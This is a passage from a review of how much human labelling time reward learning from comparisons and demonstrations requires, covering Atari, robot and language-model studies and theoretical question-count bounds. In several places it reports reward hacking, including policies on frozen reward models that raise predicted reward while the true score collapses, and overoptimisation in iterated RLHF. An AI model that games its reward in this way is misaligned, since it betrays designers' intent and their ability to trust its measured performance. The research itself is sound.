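The contractors were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, but their answers show that they also rewarded behaviour that looked promising. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", in which the policy repeated fruitless behaviour that people had once liked the look of. For instance, a policy that earns reward for approaching a ladder can keep approaching it without ever climbing. Yet rewarding promising behaviour had worked well in Enduro in 2017, and it seems like it should help most in games that need a lot of exploration. In Pong and Breakout, people favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the policy could sometimes earn more reward by missing the ball and getting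 an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they rated clips lower when the player died, although the game itself has no penalty for dying, and the policy became passive.

Simple mistakes also contributed, as people mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. When Ibarz and colleagues gave the simulated teacher similar error rates, performance fell only slightly in most games but sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. Few pairs in that game show any points being scored, so the reward model depends on a small number of informative labels, and a few wrong ones can spoil it.

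Harder tasks are likely to resemble Montezuma's Revenge more than Pong. When results come late, most clips contain no result, and labellers have to guess which behaviour will lead to one. The Atari labellers guessed badly in games that take minutes to play. Labellers can also have good reasons to prefer a lower-scoring clip. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) showed five volunteers pairs of robot clips with each clip's true score above it. In some close comparisons, most of them chose the lower-scoring clip because the other looked clumsy or indirect. A simulated teacher would count those answers as errors, although they may be what the designer wants to know.

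### Reward models that people stopped correcting

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a finished reward model could save human time by training other policies without new labels. They took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than under the normal procedure in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. These were cases of reward hacking, in which the reward model's scores kept rising while the game score collapsed.

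These reward models were fairly accurate over 1,000 steps but less accurate over 25. An error in the timing of a reward hardly matters until a policy finds a way to collect the reward repeatedly. If labels are collected during training, this behaviour starts to appear in the clips as soon as the policy uses it often, and labellers can rate those clips lower. The researchers found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models, though scores also dipped temporarily during online training, especially when labels were noisy.

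For harder tasks, a label count from one training run therefore underestimates the human time a project needs, even if that run succeeded.

Online correction may also work less well outside Atari. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model in four rounds, collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model in each. A larger reward model supplied the labels in place of humans. Reward hacking tended to decrease from round to round but never disappeared, and for most versions of the method the gains faded after the third round. The version that trained each reward model on labels from all rounds so far did much better than the others, so old labels remain somewhat useful even when an old reward model is no longer safe to train on.

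### Other ways to get more from each label

Ibarz and colleagues had given up on ensemble disagreement and chose clips at random, but they still thought that selection by uncertainty would be ideal if the estimates were good enough. A working method would be more useful in harder tasks, where each answer takes more human time, but the estimates have not obviously become easier to make. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) tried ensemble-based selection on real human comparisons of summaries and found no significant improvement over random selection. The researchers also made an artificial dataset in which they knew exactly how much of the uncertainty came from noise in the answers. Even in the best case, the ensemble's estimates of the remaining uncertainty were only weakly correlated with the true values, which probably explains why selection failed.

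Ibarz and colleagues also tried semi-supervised learning, which Christiano had recommended in his Arbital essay, but a leading technique of the time helped little and made training less stable. Starting the reward model from a network already trained on photographs helped slightly in a few games. Asking for comparisons between two clips of the expert player made no difference.

### Demonstrations outside Atari

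In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) used the idea behind automatic labels with language models. They asked people for a few examples of their own writing and treated each as better than anything the model wrote for the same prompt. While the 2018 system made its automatic labels once, from the policy's earliest clips, Shaikh and colleagues kept making new ones from the model's latest output. When they instead generated all the model's texts at the start, the method's average win rate against alternatives, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 70% to 57%.

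One of the researchers also wrote four emails as demonstrations and labelled 500 pairs of the model's texts. Comparing the ordinary model's texts brought no improvement because neither text was much like what the researcher wanted, which is the exploration problem again. When the researchers first trained the model on the four emails and then compared its new texts, it took more than 500 comparisons to match their method. The ratio of comparisons to emails is over 125 to one, but it comes from one person and counts examples instead of minutes. If an email takes ten minutes to write and a comparison takes 20 seconds, the emails take 40 minutes and 500 comparisons take 2.8 hours, so the human time saved is closer to a factor of four.

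In robotics, the main difficulty is that people demonstrate some things carefully and neglect others. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but forget to keep the arm away from a bystander. A reward function learned from the whole demonstration will then give no weight to the distance from the bystander. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method that looks for signs of neglect in the demonstrations, discards what the demonstrations imply about the neglected features, and has people compare options to learn about those features. In simulation, after five comparisons, its learned reward led to choices that scored 13% better than those of a standard method that treated the demonstrations as reliable for every feature. It also did better in a study with 12 people. However, it needs a list of every feature that might matter, and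 the tasks had only three or four that did.

The same study is one of the few to compare how much effort the two kinds of feedback take. Its participants rated comparisons much lower for physical demand than a separate group of 12 had rated moving the robot's arm by hand (3.8 against 31.7 on average). The difference in overall workload was smaller (17.4 against 24.2) and not statistically significant. For a physical robot, a minute of demonstration may therefore be considerably more tiring than a minute of comparison, a difference that counting hours leaves out.

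Demonstrations also leave out failures. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three robot reward models trained on few or no real failures. One was trained on successful demonstrations and artificially altered copies of them. The models matched people's judgments of which of two attempts was better 72% to 77% of the time when the task was picking up and placing objects, and 52% to 62% of the time when it involved tools, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to give high rewards to anything that looked like progress, even when the robot knocked over a bowl or spilled nuts. Collecting real failures takes robot time, and someone has to judge them, so demonstrations cannot replace all of the labelling.

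Learning from demonstrations is also sensitive to small visual differences. In the Atari experiments, the researchers accidentally blacked out the score slightly differently in the recordings and in the screen images given to the policy. In the games that depended most on demonstrations, this reduced scores to zero, and every attempt to make the policy less sensitive hurt performance. This matters for robotics because a real robot's view of a task rarely matches its human teacher's exactly.

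For some tasks, nobody can give a demonstration. Carroll gives the examples of controlling a robot with ten arms and running an economy, where people might still be able to say which of two results they prefer. The one-legged robot's backflip in 2017 was another such task. The robot could learn it by starting with random movement and using an hour of human comparisons. On a harder task of this kind, the policy would produce no clips worth comparing, as happened in Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations.

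## How many questions theory says are needed

Demonstrations can replace comparisons because an hour of play contains much more information than an hour of answers. A learner could also manage with fewer answers by getting more information from each one, but a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities. Zhou and Biyik attribute the poor efficiency of learning from comparisons to this limit and consider thousands of questions impractical. Most answers carry less than one bit. If the learner is already 98% sure what a perfectly reliable person will say, the answer adds only about 0.14 bits on average.

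Suppose a heating system has to learn what a warm evening is worth to a household, and the value is between $0 and $10. The system can ask whether the household would pay a given price. If it starts at $5 and halves the remaining range with each answer, 10 questions are enough to find the value to within a cent, because the range contains 1,000 one-cent intervals and 10 yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024.

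A learner that picks prices at random needs many more questions, because earlier answers already settle most of the ones it asks. After n random questions, the gap between the highest price the household accepted and the lowest it refused averages about 2/n of the range. Narrowing that gap to a cent takes about 2,000 questions, 200 times as many as halving. The advantage of halving grows with precision, since each extra decimal place adds only three or four questions to halving but multiplies the number of random questions by ten.

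These figures assume that the household never makes a mistake. If a quarter of its answers are wrong, whatever the price, information theory limits each answer to 1 − H bits, where H is the uncertainty that the mistakes add:

H = −0.25 × log₂(0.25) − 0.75 × log₂(0.75) ≈ 0.81

Each answer then carries at most 0.19 bits. Picking out one of 1,000 values takes just under 10 bits, so the learner needs at least 53 answers, five times as many as before. Precision is still practical when the rate of mistakes is constant, because another decimal place adds only about 18 answers to the minimum.

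### When close calls produce the mistakes

People do not make mistakes at a constant rate. A household that values a warm evening at $5 will almost never agree to pay $9, but it may well hesitate at $5.10. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for this, because it makes the probability of each answer depend on the difference in reward. Let the reward for a warm evening be w dollars minus the price, and the reward for a cold one be zero. Then:

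P(household pays) = 1 / (1 + exp(price − w))

A price $1 below the true value gets a yes 73% of the time. At 10 cents below, the figure is 52.5%.

Halving the range therefore moves the questions towards the prices at which the answers are least reliable. Once the range extends only 10 cents either side of the middle price, the household will accept that price between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, wherever w lies in the range, so the answer provides only about 0.0006 bits of information about w.

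Fisher information measures how much an answer helps to estimate an unknown quantity, based on how strongly the probability of the answer depends on that quantity. For one comparison it equals x² × P × (1 − P), where x is the difference between the options in the feature that w multiplies. Here the options differ by one warm evening, so x is 1. P × (1 − P) is never more than 1/4, so n answers contain at most n/4 units of information. The variance of an unbiased estimate is at least 1 divided by the total information, which gives:

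standard error ≥ 2/√n

A standard error of 10 cents takes at least 400 answers, and a standard error of one cent takes at least 40,000. Better questions cannot lower these minimums, because no price yields more than 1/4 unit of Fisher information per answer.

Random questions are now much less wasteful. If w is $5 and the learner draws prices at random between $0 and $10, an answer gives about 0.1 units of information on average, compared with a maximum of 0.25.

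| Household's mistakes | Chosen questions, to 10 cents | Chosen questions, to 1 cent | Random questions, to 1 cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 10 | About 2,000 |
| More common near the true value | At least 400 | At least 40,000 | About 100,000 |

Good questions reduce the number of answers needed by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 200. With either kind of question, each extra decimal place of precision requires a hundred times as many answers.

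The limit would be looser if the options could differ by more. A question about ten warm evenings at once has x = 10, which raises the maximum information a hundredfold. But that helps only if the household can judge a $50 deal to within the same number of cents as a $5 one, which seems unlikely. Settling for less precision is more promising, because a heating system that is wrong by 10 cents about the value of a warm evening will usually do the same thing as one that is exactly right.

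### Exploring first and asking afterwards

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, proved that a learner can get as close to the best policy as its designer wants without asking more questions for the extra accuracy. Their algorithm separates exploring from asking. The program first explores without anyone having to watch, rewarded only for reaching situations it has rarely seen, and records what happens.

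The algorithm then selects a small number of the recorded actions, and a person judges each one as good or bad on its own, rather than comparing it with another. The algorithm chooses these actions one at a time. At each step, it considers all the models of the person's answers that would be hard to tell apart using the actions already chosen, and adds the recorded action on which two of those models could disagree most. Finally, it fits a model to the person's answers, treats an action as good if the model gives "good" a probability above one half, and works out a policy from the recorded experience. A new task in the same environment needs new answers but no new exploration.

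The selection does not depend on the answers, so all the questions can be sent out at once, to as many labellers as are available.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of questions is at most

H × dim² / Δ²

where H is the number of steps in an episode, since the algorithm learns a separate reward for each step. Δ is how far the person's answers stay from a coin toss. If an expert gives the right answer at least 80% of the time on every action, Δ is 0.3. If the figure is 55%, Δ is 0.05, and the bound is 36 times as large.

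The remaining term, dim, measures the complexity of the set of response models the designer allows. It is the larger of two numbers, the eluder dimension and the Kolmogorov dimension. The eluder dimension reflects how long a person's answers can keep being surprising, and is based on the longest sequence of actions in which each new action could still separate two models that nearly agree on all the earlier ones. The Kolmogorov dimension reflects how quickly the number of distinguishable models grows as the designer counts smaller differences between them. For a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features, both dimensions are at most proportional to d, so twice as many features would mean about four times as many questions.

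The bound does not depend on how accurate the policy must be. Kong and Yang's learner has an easier job than the one in the heating example, where accuracy required a great many questions. Rewards in their setting are either 0 or 1, and the margin Δ rules out probabilities too close to one half. Once the estimated probabilities fall on the right side of one half, every recorded action has exactly the right reward, and further answers would add nothing. Making the policy more accurate then takes more exploration, which uses computer time rather than human time. In the simplest version, the number of episodes grows roughly with the number of possible situations and with the inverse square of the permitted error.

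The assumptions are demanding. A single action that divides opinion almost evenly makes Δ tiny for the whole problem, although Kong and Yang say a weaker condition also works. The true pattern of answers must belong to the set of models the designer chose in advance. Repeated answers must also be independent, but a person who hears the same question twice will probably repeat the first answer, so the designer would need several labellers. The classes that Kong and Yang list as having a manageable eluder dimension, such as linear functions and polynomials of limited degree, do not include the neural networks that most practical reward models use.

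They also ran a small simulation with a linear reward. Their algorithm needed about 70 answers to get within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with about 200 for a learner that did not choose its questions. With the number of questions fixed, raising Δ from 0.02 to 0.1 cut the average error from 0.05 to 0.005, so reliable answers mattered at least as much as well-chosen questions.

### Paying for the hardest pairs

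A bound like Kong and Yang's covers the worst case, so it can badly overstate how many questions an easy problem needs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives a guarantee that depends on the particular problem. The learner has a fixed set of pairs of chatbot responses and must work out which response people prefer in each pair. The paper assumes that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward is linear in known features.

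The main term in their bound comes from dividing the labels among the pairs in the best possible way. For any division, each pair has a ratio:

variance of the estimated reward gap / (true reward gap)²

The pair with the highest ratio determines how many labels the learner needs, and the best division makes that highest ratio as low as possible. The learner only has to know which response in each pair is better, so a rough estimate is enough when the gap is wide, but a near-tie needs an accurate one.

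The true gaps are unknown, so the learner works in rounds. After each round it drops the pairs whose winner is already clear, tightens its standard of accuracy and asks about the rest. After the last round it repeats all the questions, because the statistical guarantee for the final reward model holds only if the answers used to fit it did not influence which questions were asked, and the first set of answers did. Repeating the questions nearly doubles the human time.

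Zhao and Jun illustrate the benefit with d unrelated pairs, all with a reward gap of 1 except for one near-tie with a gap of ε. A standard method that reduces uncertainty evenly needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it keeps collecting labels on the easy pairs until the hard one is settled. The simpler version of their method that they analysed for this example always picks the pair whose winner is furthest from being settled, and needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

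The near-tie still takes 1/ε² labels, as in the heating example. If all 100 pairs were near-ties, both methods would need 10,000 labels, and choosing which pairs to ask about would save none. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the labels needed by any method with the same guarantee. The main term in their own method's label count is within a constant factor of that bound. The factor depends on how one-sided the clearest preference is. It is about 1.2 if people choose the better response 88% of the time in the clearest pair, and about 19 if they choose it 99.3% of the time.

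Near-ties may not be worth so many labels, because choosing the wrong one of two almost equally good responses does almost no harm. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should do more than find the best response, and that a measure based only on the winner leaves out mistakes about the second and third best. This is a fair point for training, because a policy that still writes mediocre responses has to learn which of them are less bad. But it applies better to clear differences than to near-ties, where mistakes still do little harm.

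The simpler version was tested on a public collection of human judgements about chatbot replies, released by the AI company Anthropic. With the same number of labels, it led to more accurate predictions of held-out judgements than five other selection rules, including random choice. Only the last, linear layer of the reward model was trained, which matches the theory but leaves out most of what happens in practice. In another 2026 test on language models, random selection did as well.

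### A simulation with 413 questions

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, studied a case in which each question is slow. They want to adjust wearable devices that help people move, such as exoskeletons, to what each user cares about. They assumed each question takes two minutes, because the user has to try a new setting before comparing it with the previous one. The learner also has to learn how settings affect the user's body at the same time as it learns the reward.

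One experiment simulated 30 users, each with a different reward over eight outcomes, and counted the questions the learner needed to predict preferences with 10% error. The test pairs included an equal share of difficult ones.

| How the learner chose questions | Questions | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| By information gain | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| By boundary lookahead | 413 | 13.8 hours |

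Information gain, which Zhou and Biyik prefer, selects the question whose answer is expected to reveal the most about the reward. Park and Collins's own rule is boundary lookahead. For each candidate setting, the learner simulates the outcome and the user's answer, then updates its models as if both had happened. It then calculates how much uncertainty would remain about a group of other settings that the user might find about as good as the current one. A question therefore scores well if its answer would help with many close decisions.

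Boundary lookahead needed nearly 14 hours of trying on settings per user, 18 hours less than random questions. This is a reduction by a factor of 2.3, close to the factor of 2.5 in the heating example with realistic mistakes and far below the factor of 200 without them. Nearly 14 hours is still a lot to ask of one person. But when Park and Collins tested only pairs with a moderate or large reward gap, the same rule reached 10% error after about 50 questions, or under two hours. Dropping near-ties from the test therefore cut the number of questions by a factor of about eight, whereas choosing better questions cut it by a factor of 2.3.

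With few outcomes, information gain needed fewer questions than random choice, but its advantage shrank as Park and Collins added outcomes, and at the largest number they tested it needed more questions than random choice. They suggest that in a large space it picks questions about regions where the learner has little data and its possible reward models predict different rewards. Resolving those differences may provide information without helping with the choices the user will actually face. Boundary lookahead kept its advantage throughout the range they tested. This is encouraging for complex domains, but even the largest of these simulations had far fewer dimensions than the text or video that a neural reward model handles.

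Other mistakes could do more harm than poor questions. Leaving out an outcome that users cared about sharply increased the error, while including irrelevant ones did only modest harm. A linear reward model never got its error down to 10%, even with boundary lookahead, because the simulated users' preferences were not linear. After 1,000 questions, boundary lookahead and information gain found about equally good settings when the device could use its full range, but boundary lookahead did better when Park and Collins restricted some of the controls and the learner had to find a new best setting without asking more questions. They have not yet tried the method on real people, who get tired and change their minds over 14 hours.

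### Many objectives and many people

These results are all about learning one reward from one source of answers. Nayebi (2026) asks in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* how much communication several people and AI systems need to agree about several objectives. There are N participants and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective gives a score to every possible state of its task, and the participants start with different beliefs about which state they are in. They exchange messages until, with high probability, any two participants' expected scores on each objective differ by at most ε.

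Nayebi proves that in the worst case this takes at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε) bits

even if all the participants are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Going from one objective and two participants to five objectives and ten participants multiplies this minimum by 125.

The dependence on M makes sense because the proof makes the objectives unrelated, so agreeing on one gives no information about the next. The dependence on N² is less convincing. In the proof in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, each participant holds a private number and everyone must agree on the total. Nayebi counts the communication for every pair separately. But the participants could send rounded numbers to one coordinator, who adds them and sends back the result, and the communication would then grow only a little faster than N. This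 example therefore does not appear to need N² communication, though others might.

For one objective, one person and one AI system, the general bound grows only as log(1/ε). The number of answers grew just as slowly in the example of halving the price range, where a thousandfold gain in precision took 10 answers. So the bound does not show that learning a single reward function must take many questions. The heating example gives a much higher minimum because it includes human error, which Nayebi's ideal participants don't have.

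A stronger bound applies when no single bit of a message can change beliefs by more than a limited factor and the participants first reconcile their starting beliefs in a particular way:

M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε)) bits

Here D is the number of possible states in a task, and ν measures how far apart the participants' beliefs are at the start. Just twenty yes-or-no features produce about a million states, so D can be enormous. But if the reward is a weighted sum of those features, Kong and Yang's bound grows with the square of the number of features, which here is 400. The two bounds count different things, but they show how much a learner gains when an answer about one case also gives it information about others. Reward models are useful because they generalize in this way, which Nayebi's worst case rules out.

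Nayebi also gives upper limits, which show that agreement is always possible. Ideal participants need at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. The 2025 version also includes a tiny example for participants with limited computing power who must still behave almost like ideal ones. With one person, one AI system and a single possible state, the upper limit on computing steps has about 26 billion digits. This limit is a guarantee for one protocol, so real systems may need fewer steps.

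Agreement also differs fundamentally from reward learning. In the version with limited computing power, Nayebi assumes that every participant, including the AI system, can already work out the score of any state. A system that learns from comparisons does not yet have that ability, and the human hours are needed to teach it.

Nayebi makes a more directly relevant argument that, with many possible states and a limited number of samples, some harmful states will be missing from the data, so no reward can be safe from reward hacking everywhere. If one clip in 100,000 shows a dangerous behaviour, for example, a labeller who compares 5,000 random pairs of clips has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where mistakes would be most harmful. For such rare failures, choosing the questions could reduce the number needed by far more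 than a factor of two or three, provided that someone already knows which situations those are.

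## Reusing experience: PEBBLE and its tests with imperfect simulated teachers

Kong and Yang's learner explores on its own before it asks anyone a question. Two years earlier, *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) had tried something similar on simulated robots, with neural networks and no guarantees. It aimed to fix two weaknesses of the 2017 system. That system explored poorly, a problem Ibarz and colleagues had tackled with demonstrations. It also used "on-policy" algorithms, which learn only from the policy's latest behaviour and then discard it, so training needed a great deal of behaviour and long supervision.

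### Explore, ask, relabel

PEBBLE begins with 10,000 steps of exploration without any task. The program compares each state it reaches (the positions and speeds of the robot's joints, for example) with all the states it has stored:

exploration reward = log(distance to the k-th nearest stored state)

The policy gets a larger reward for reaching unusual states than for reaching states close to many others. It therefore learns to move in varied ways, so the first clips that people see differ enough to be worth comparing.

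PEBBLE then alternates between two stages. In the first, it asks for a batch of comparisons, usually choosing pairs for which the predicted preference is closest to 50%, and retrains the reward model. In the second, the policy trains with an "off-policy" algorithm, which stores the robot's past steps and learns from them repeatedly. Each stored reward came from the reward model in use at the time. If an early model gave a high score to a robot lying on its back, the policy would keep learning from that score long after people's answers had corrected the model. PEBBLE therefore recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes.

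Exploration most directly reduces the number of questions needed, because it makes the early answers more informative. Off-policy learning mainly saves computing, since the policy needs fewer new steps, and relabelling makes it safe to reuse the old ones. But reusing experience also gets more out of each answer. With 1,400 labels on a four-legged robot, relabelling raised performance considerably, and exploration raised it further.

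### Gains over the 2017 method

Almost all the tests used a simulated teacher that never made a mistake. The last column shows how long a person would need at four seconds per answer.

| Simulated tasks | Labels given to PEBBLE | Equivalent human time |
|---|---|---|
| Running or walking (three robots) | 400 to 1,400 | 27 minutes to 1.6 hours |
| Closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door, pressing a button | 2,500 to 10,000 | 2.8 to 11 hours |
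| Opening a drawer, sweeping an object into a hole | 25,000 or 50,000 | 28 or 56 hours |

On the running and walking tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels did as well as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method, even with 2,100 labels, did worse than its own algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE therefore saved at least a third of the labels on these tasks, but the exact saving is unknown because the older method never matched true-reward training. PEBBLE also did better on all six manipulation tasks with a similar or smaller number of labels.

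The advantage held in harder tasks, but they required many more labels. The largest budget, for tasks as simple as opening a drawer, was nine times what Christiano and colleagues had used for an Atari game.

Lee and colleagues also trained a few behaviours with their own answers. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, down from 900 in 2017. A two-legged robot learned to walk on both legs from 200 comparisons, whereas the benchmark's own reward function had produced a high-scoring walk on one leg. At four seconds each, 50 answers would take about three minutes, but the researchers report only that no experiment needed more than an hour of human time, which is roughly what the 2017 backflip took. It is therefore unclear how much human time the 18-fold cut in questions saved.

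### Six simulated teachers

Later in 2021, in *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), the same researchers and Anca Dragan called perfect teachers unrealistic, although most of their own results relied on them. They defined six simulated teachers, all based on a known reward function.

| Teacher | How it compares two clips |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher total reward |
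| Stoc | Picks a clip with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, so it errs mostly on close calls |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however clear the choice |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both clips earn too little |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the two totals are close |
| Myopic | Counts each step 10% less than the one after it |

The threshold for Skip and Equal is 10% of the current policy's average return over a clip of that length, so it rises as the policy improves. Myopic puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step clip.

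The researchers ran PEBBLE and the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks, and divided each score by the score from training on the true reward. PEBBLE scored higher in most cases. Both methods did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal. On the four-legged robot, Skip and Equal, which could skip questions or declare ties, were more useful than Oracle, which always chose. Both methods often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Lee and colleagues plotted these drops without quantifying them, but thought them serious enough to call for new algorithms.

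Ibarz and colleagues found that people mislabelled 5% to 10% of Atari pairs, so an error rate of 10% is not a harsh test. By the formula for information per answer, a teacher with this error rate still provides up to 0.53 bits, so in principle about twice as many answers should make up for its mistakes. In practice, the 2017 correction for random answers barely helped.

B-Pref also compared rules for choosing questions, using PEBBLE on the four-legged robot:

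- random choice
- disagreement among three reward models
- entropy, which favours pairs with a predicted preference near 50%
- coverage, which picks pairs as different from one another as possible
- coverage combined with disagreement or with entropy

Disagreement and entropy worked best. Coverage alone was no better than random choice, and it made selection slower. The Equal teacher judged more of the uncertain pairs to be ties than other pairs, but the uncertain pairs still led to better policies. In PEBBLE's own tests, uncertainty similarly helped on the four-legged robot and generally on the harder manipulation tasks, but not on easier ones. These results are more favourable to active selection than those from the Atari experiments, but the Equal teacher recognises ties by adding up rewards that no person can see.

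Each simulated teacher also has only one flaw, and people have flaws that none of the teachers share. The human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's preferences shift with what they have been led to believe the learner can do. Apart from the moving thresholds, all six teachers answer the same way whatever the learner's abilities.

People may judge a clip by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available, rather than by total reward, as PEBBLE and B-Pref assume. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained some people to judge by total reward and others by regret. Each group's answers moved closer to the model it had been taught. Reward functions learned from the regret group's answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from the total-reward group's.

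Recent papers still use B-Pref's simulated teachers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adds B-Pref's kind of noise until 16% or 28% of the labels have changed. In *PB²* (2025), the teacher answers at random when two clips score nearly the same. The paper attributes this behavior to B-Pref's Equal teacher, but that teacher would declare a tie, which is much more helpful.

### Starting from earlier tasks

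A robot that has already learned to open windows and drawers should not need thousands of answers to learn about doors. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) therefore trains the reward model on ten earlier manipulation tasks before collecting any answers about a new one. It uses meta-learning to find starting parameter values that allow the model to predict accurately after a few training steps on a new task's answers. Each time new answers arrive, the system resets the parameters to those values and retrains on all the answers so far. A version that started from the pretrained values but never reset to them did worse.

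With a perfect simulated teacher, the method needed about a twentieth as many labels as PEBBLE. With budgets ranging from 200 labels for closing a window to 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole, it solved almost all of six new tasks nearly every time, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few labels.

The earlier tasks also needed labels, with 6,000 comparisons for each of 25 variations of each of the ten tasks, or 1.5 million in all. A program computed the labels from known reward functions. At four seconds per comparison, people would have needed about 1,700 hours. The twentyfold saving doesn't count this work, which is worth doing once if many new tasks follow.

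Hejna and Sadigh also dropped the exploration phase from both PEBBLE and their own method because it did not greatly improve results on manipulation tasks. They suspect that a walking robot soon finds most of the movements that matter, whereas an arm has to reach an object before it can do anything interesting with it. If so, the exploration phase, PEBBLE's most direct way of reducing the number of questions, works best in locomotion, the simpler of its two domains.

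### When a person answered

Cutting the number of questions by a factor of 20 made it practical for a person to answer them. One expert, who knew both the method and the benchmarks, trained four policies at once on each task, two with PEBBLE and two with the pretrained reward model. The last column assumes that the reported time covers all four policies.

| Task | Questions per policy | Total time | Time per question |
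|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point to a goal | 36 | 22 minutes | 9 seconds |
| Reaching with a simple arm | 48 | 28 minutes | 9 seconds |
| Closing a window | 64 | 45 minutes | 11 seconds |
| Closing a door | 100 | 1 hour | 9 seconds |

These times include waiting for the policies to train, so the expert may have answered as quickly as the Atari contractors did. Even so, the expert had to be there two or three times as long as you would estimate from the number of answers alone.

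PEBBLE could not learn to close the window from the expert's answers at all. It made some progress with the door, probably because a robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it, without first finding the handle. The pretrained reward model also struggled with the door, because it rewarded the more careful approach it had learned from earlier tasks.

Working with the expert also revealed a problem that hadn't appeared with the simulated teacher. Pairs with the most disagreement among the reward models often looked identical on screen. For example, a pair might show two arm positions that differ slightly at a few joints. A program can rank these by adding up rewards, but a person can't. Hejna and Sadigh responded by letting the expert skip questions and leaving more training time between batches. In the window and door tasks, they also chose half of the questions at random, instead of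 by disagreement, to get answers they could trust. On those two tasks, the expert skipped fewer of the pretrained method's questions and answered them more accurately, because those questions more often showed the arm moving the door or window.

Three more people then trained the simple arm. The pretrained method did better than PEBBLE for all four users, and its performance dropped only when fewer than 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward. It tolerated more errors than PEBBLE had in B-Pref, though the task was easier and each person trained only one policy with each method.

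*CLARIFY* (2025) addresses the look-alike problem by choosing pairs that are easy to tell apart. It tested these choices on people by counting how many questions they could answer and how often they were right. Each human run used only 20 labels.

### Later robots and later teachers

Much of the later work still relies on simulated answers, even when the robot is real. Hejna and Sadigh tested their method on a real arm, but trained the policies in simulation on artificial labels. Their policies brought the arm closer to its goals than PEBBLE's did, but it still missed by an average of 6 cm when reaching and 6 to 19 cm when pushing a block. They counted a reach as successful within 2.5 cm of the goal and a push within 5 cm.

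*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) selects clips with plenty of movement in clearly different directions, so that people can compare them easily. It also rewards the robot for exploring places similar to those in the labelled clips. With 250 to 1,000 perfect labels per task, the best version succeeded 97% of the time on six simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 53% for PEBBLE. But a program gave all the labels, so the experiment did not test whether people find these clips easier to compare. Making 10% of the labels wrong lowered the selection rule's success rate in both tasks tested.

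When policies for four tasks were moved from simulation to a real robot arm, PEBBLE's average success fell from 80% to 34%, and SENIOR's from 98% to 84%. This is good evidence that SENIOR's policies are more robust, but weak evidence about human time.

The most direct comparison of human and simulated answers comes from *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The system needs only ten labelled pairs of clips. A network trained on videos of human activities turns each clip into a list of numbers, and a procedure called optimal transport matches unlabelled clips with similar labelled ones. Each unlabelled pair then takes its label from the labelled pairs it matches best, which gives the reward model thousands of extra labels.

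Across seven sets of recorded simulated behaviour, policies averaged 78.6 points with labels from a perfect simulated teacher and 75.5 with labels from people. Four people without a robotics background labelled the manipulation tasks, and the human labels for walking and hopping came from an earlier project. Both scores overstate how much the labels helped, because a policy learning from recordings can do well just by copying them. With every reward set to zero, the same learning algorithm averages about 54 points on these sets, so the simulated labels added about 24 points and the human labels about 21. On one walking set, the policy trained on human labels scored 91, below the 101 the algorithm could reach with zero rewards.

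Human labels have also sometimes worked better than simulated ones. On a dataset of hopping behaviour left out of that comparison, simulated labels were ineffective even in large numbers, so Luu and colleagues used human labels in their main experiments. Human labels had also done better on Ant and Enduro in 2017.

They then trained a real arm with human answers, five for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. It lifted the banana in eight of ten attempts and opened the drawer in seven of ten. Without the extra labels it succeeded five times in each task, and with plain imitation it succeeded twice with the banana and four times with the drawer. Ten attempts are few, but both the robot and the human comparisons were real. The comparisons were a small part of the human work, because someone first recorded 40 to 50 attempts per task by steering the arm from a keyboard, which must have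 taken far longer than answering ten questions.

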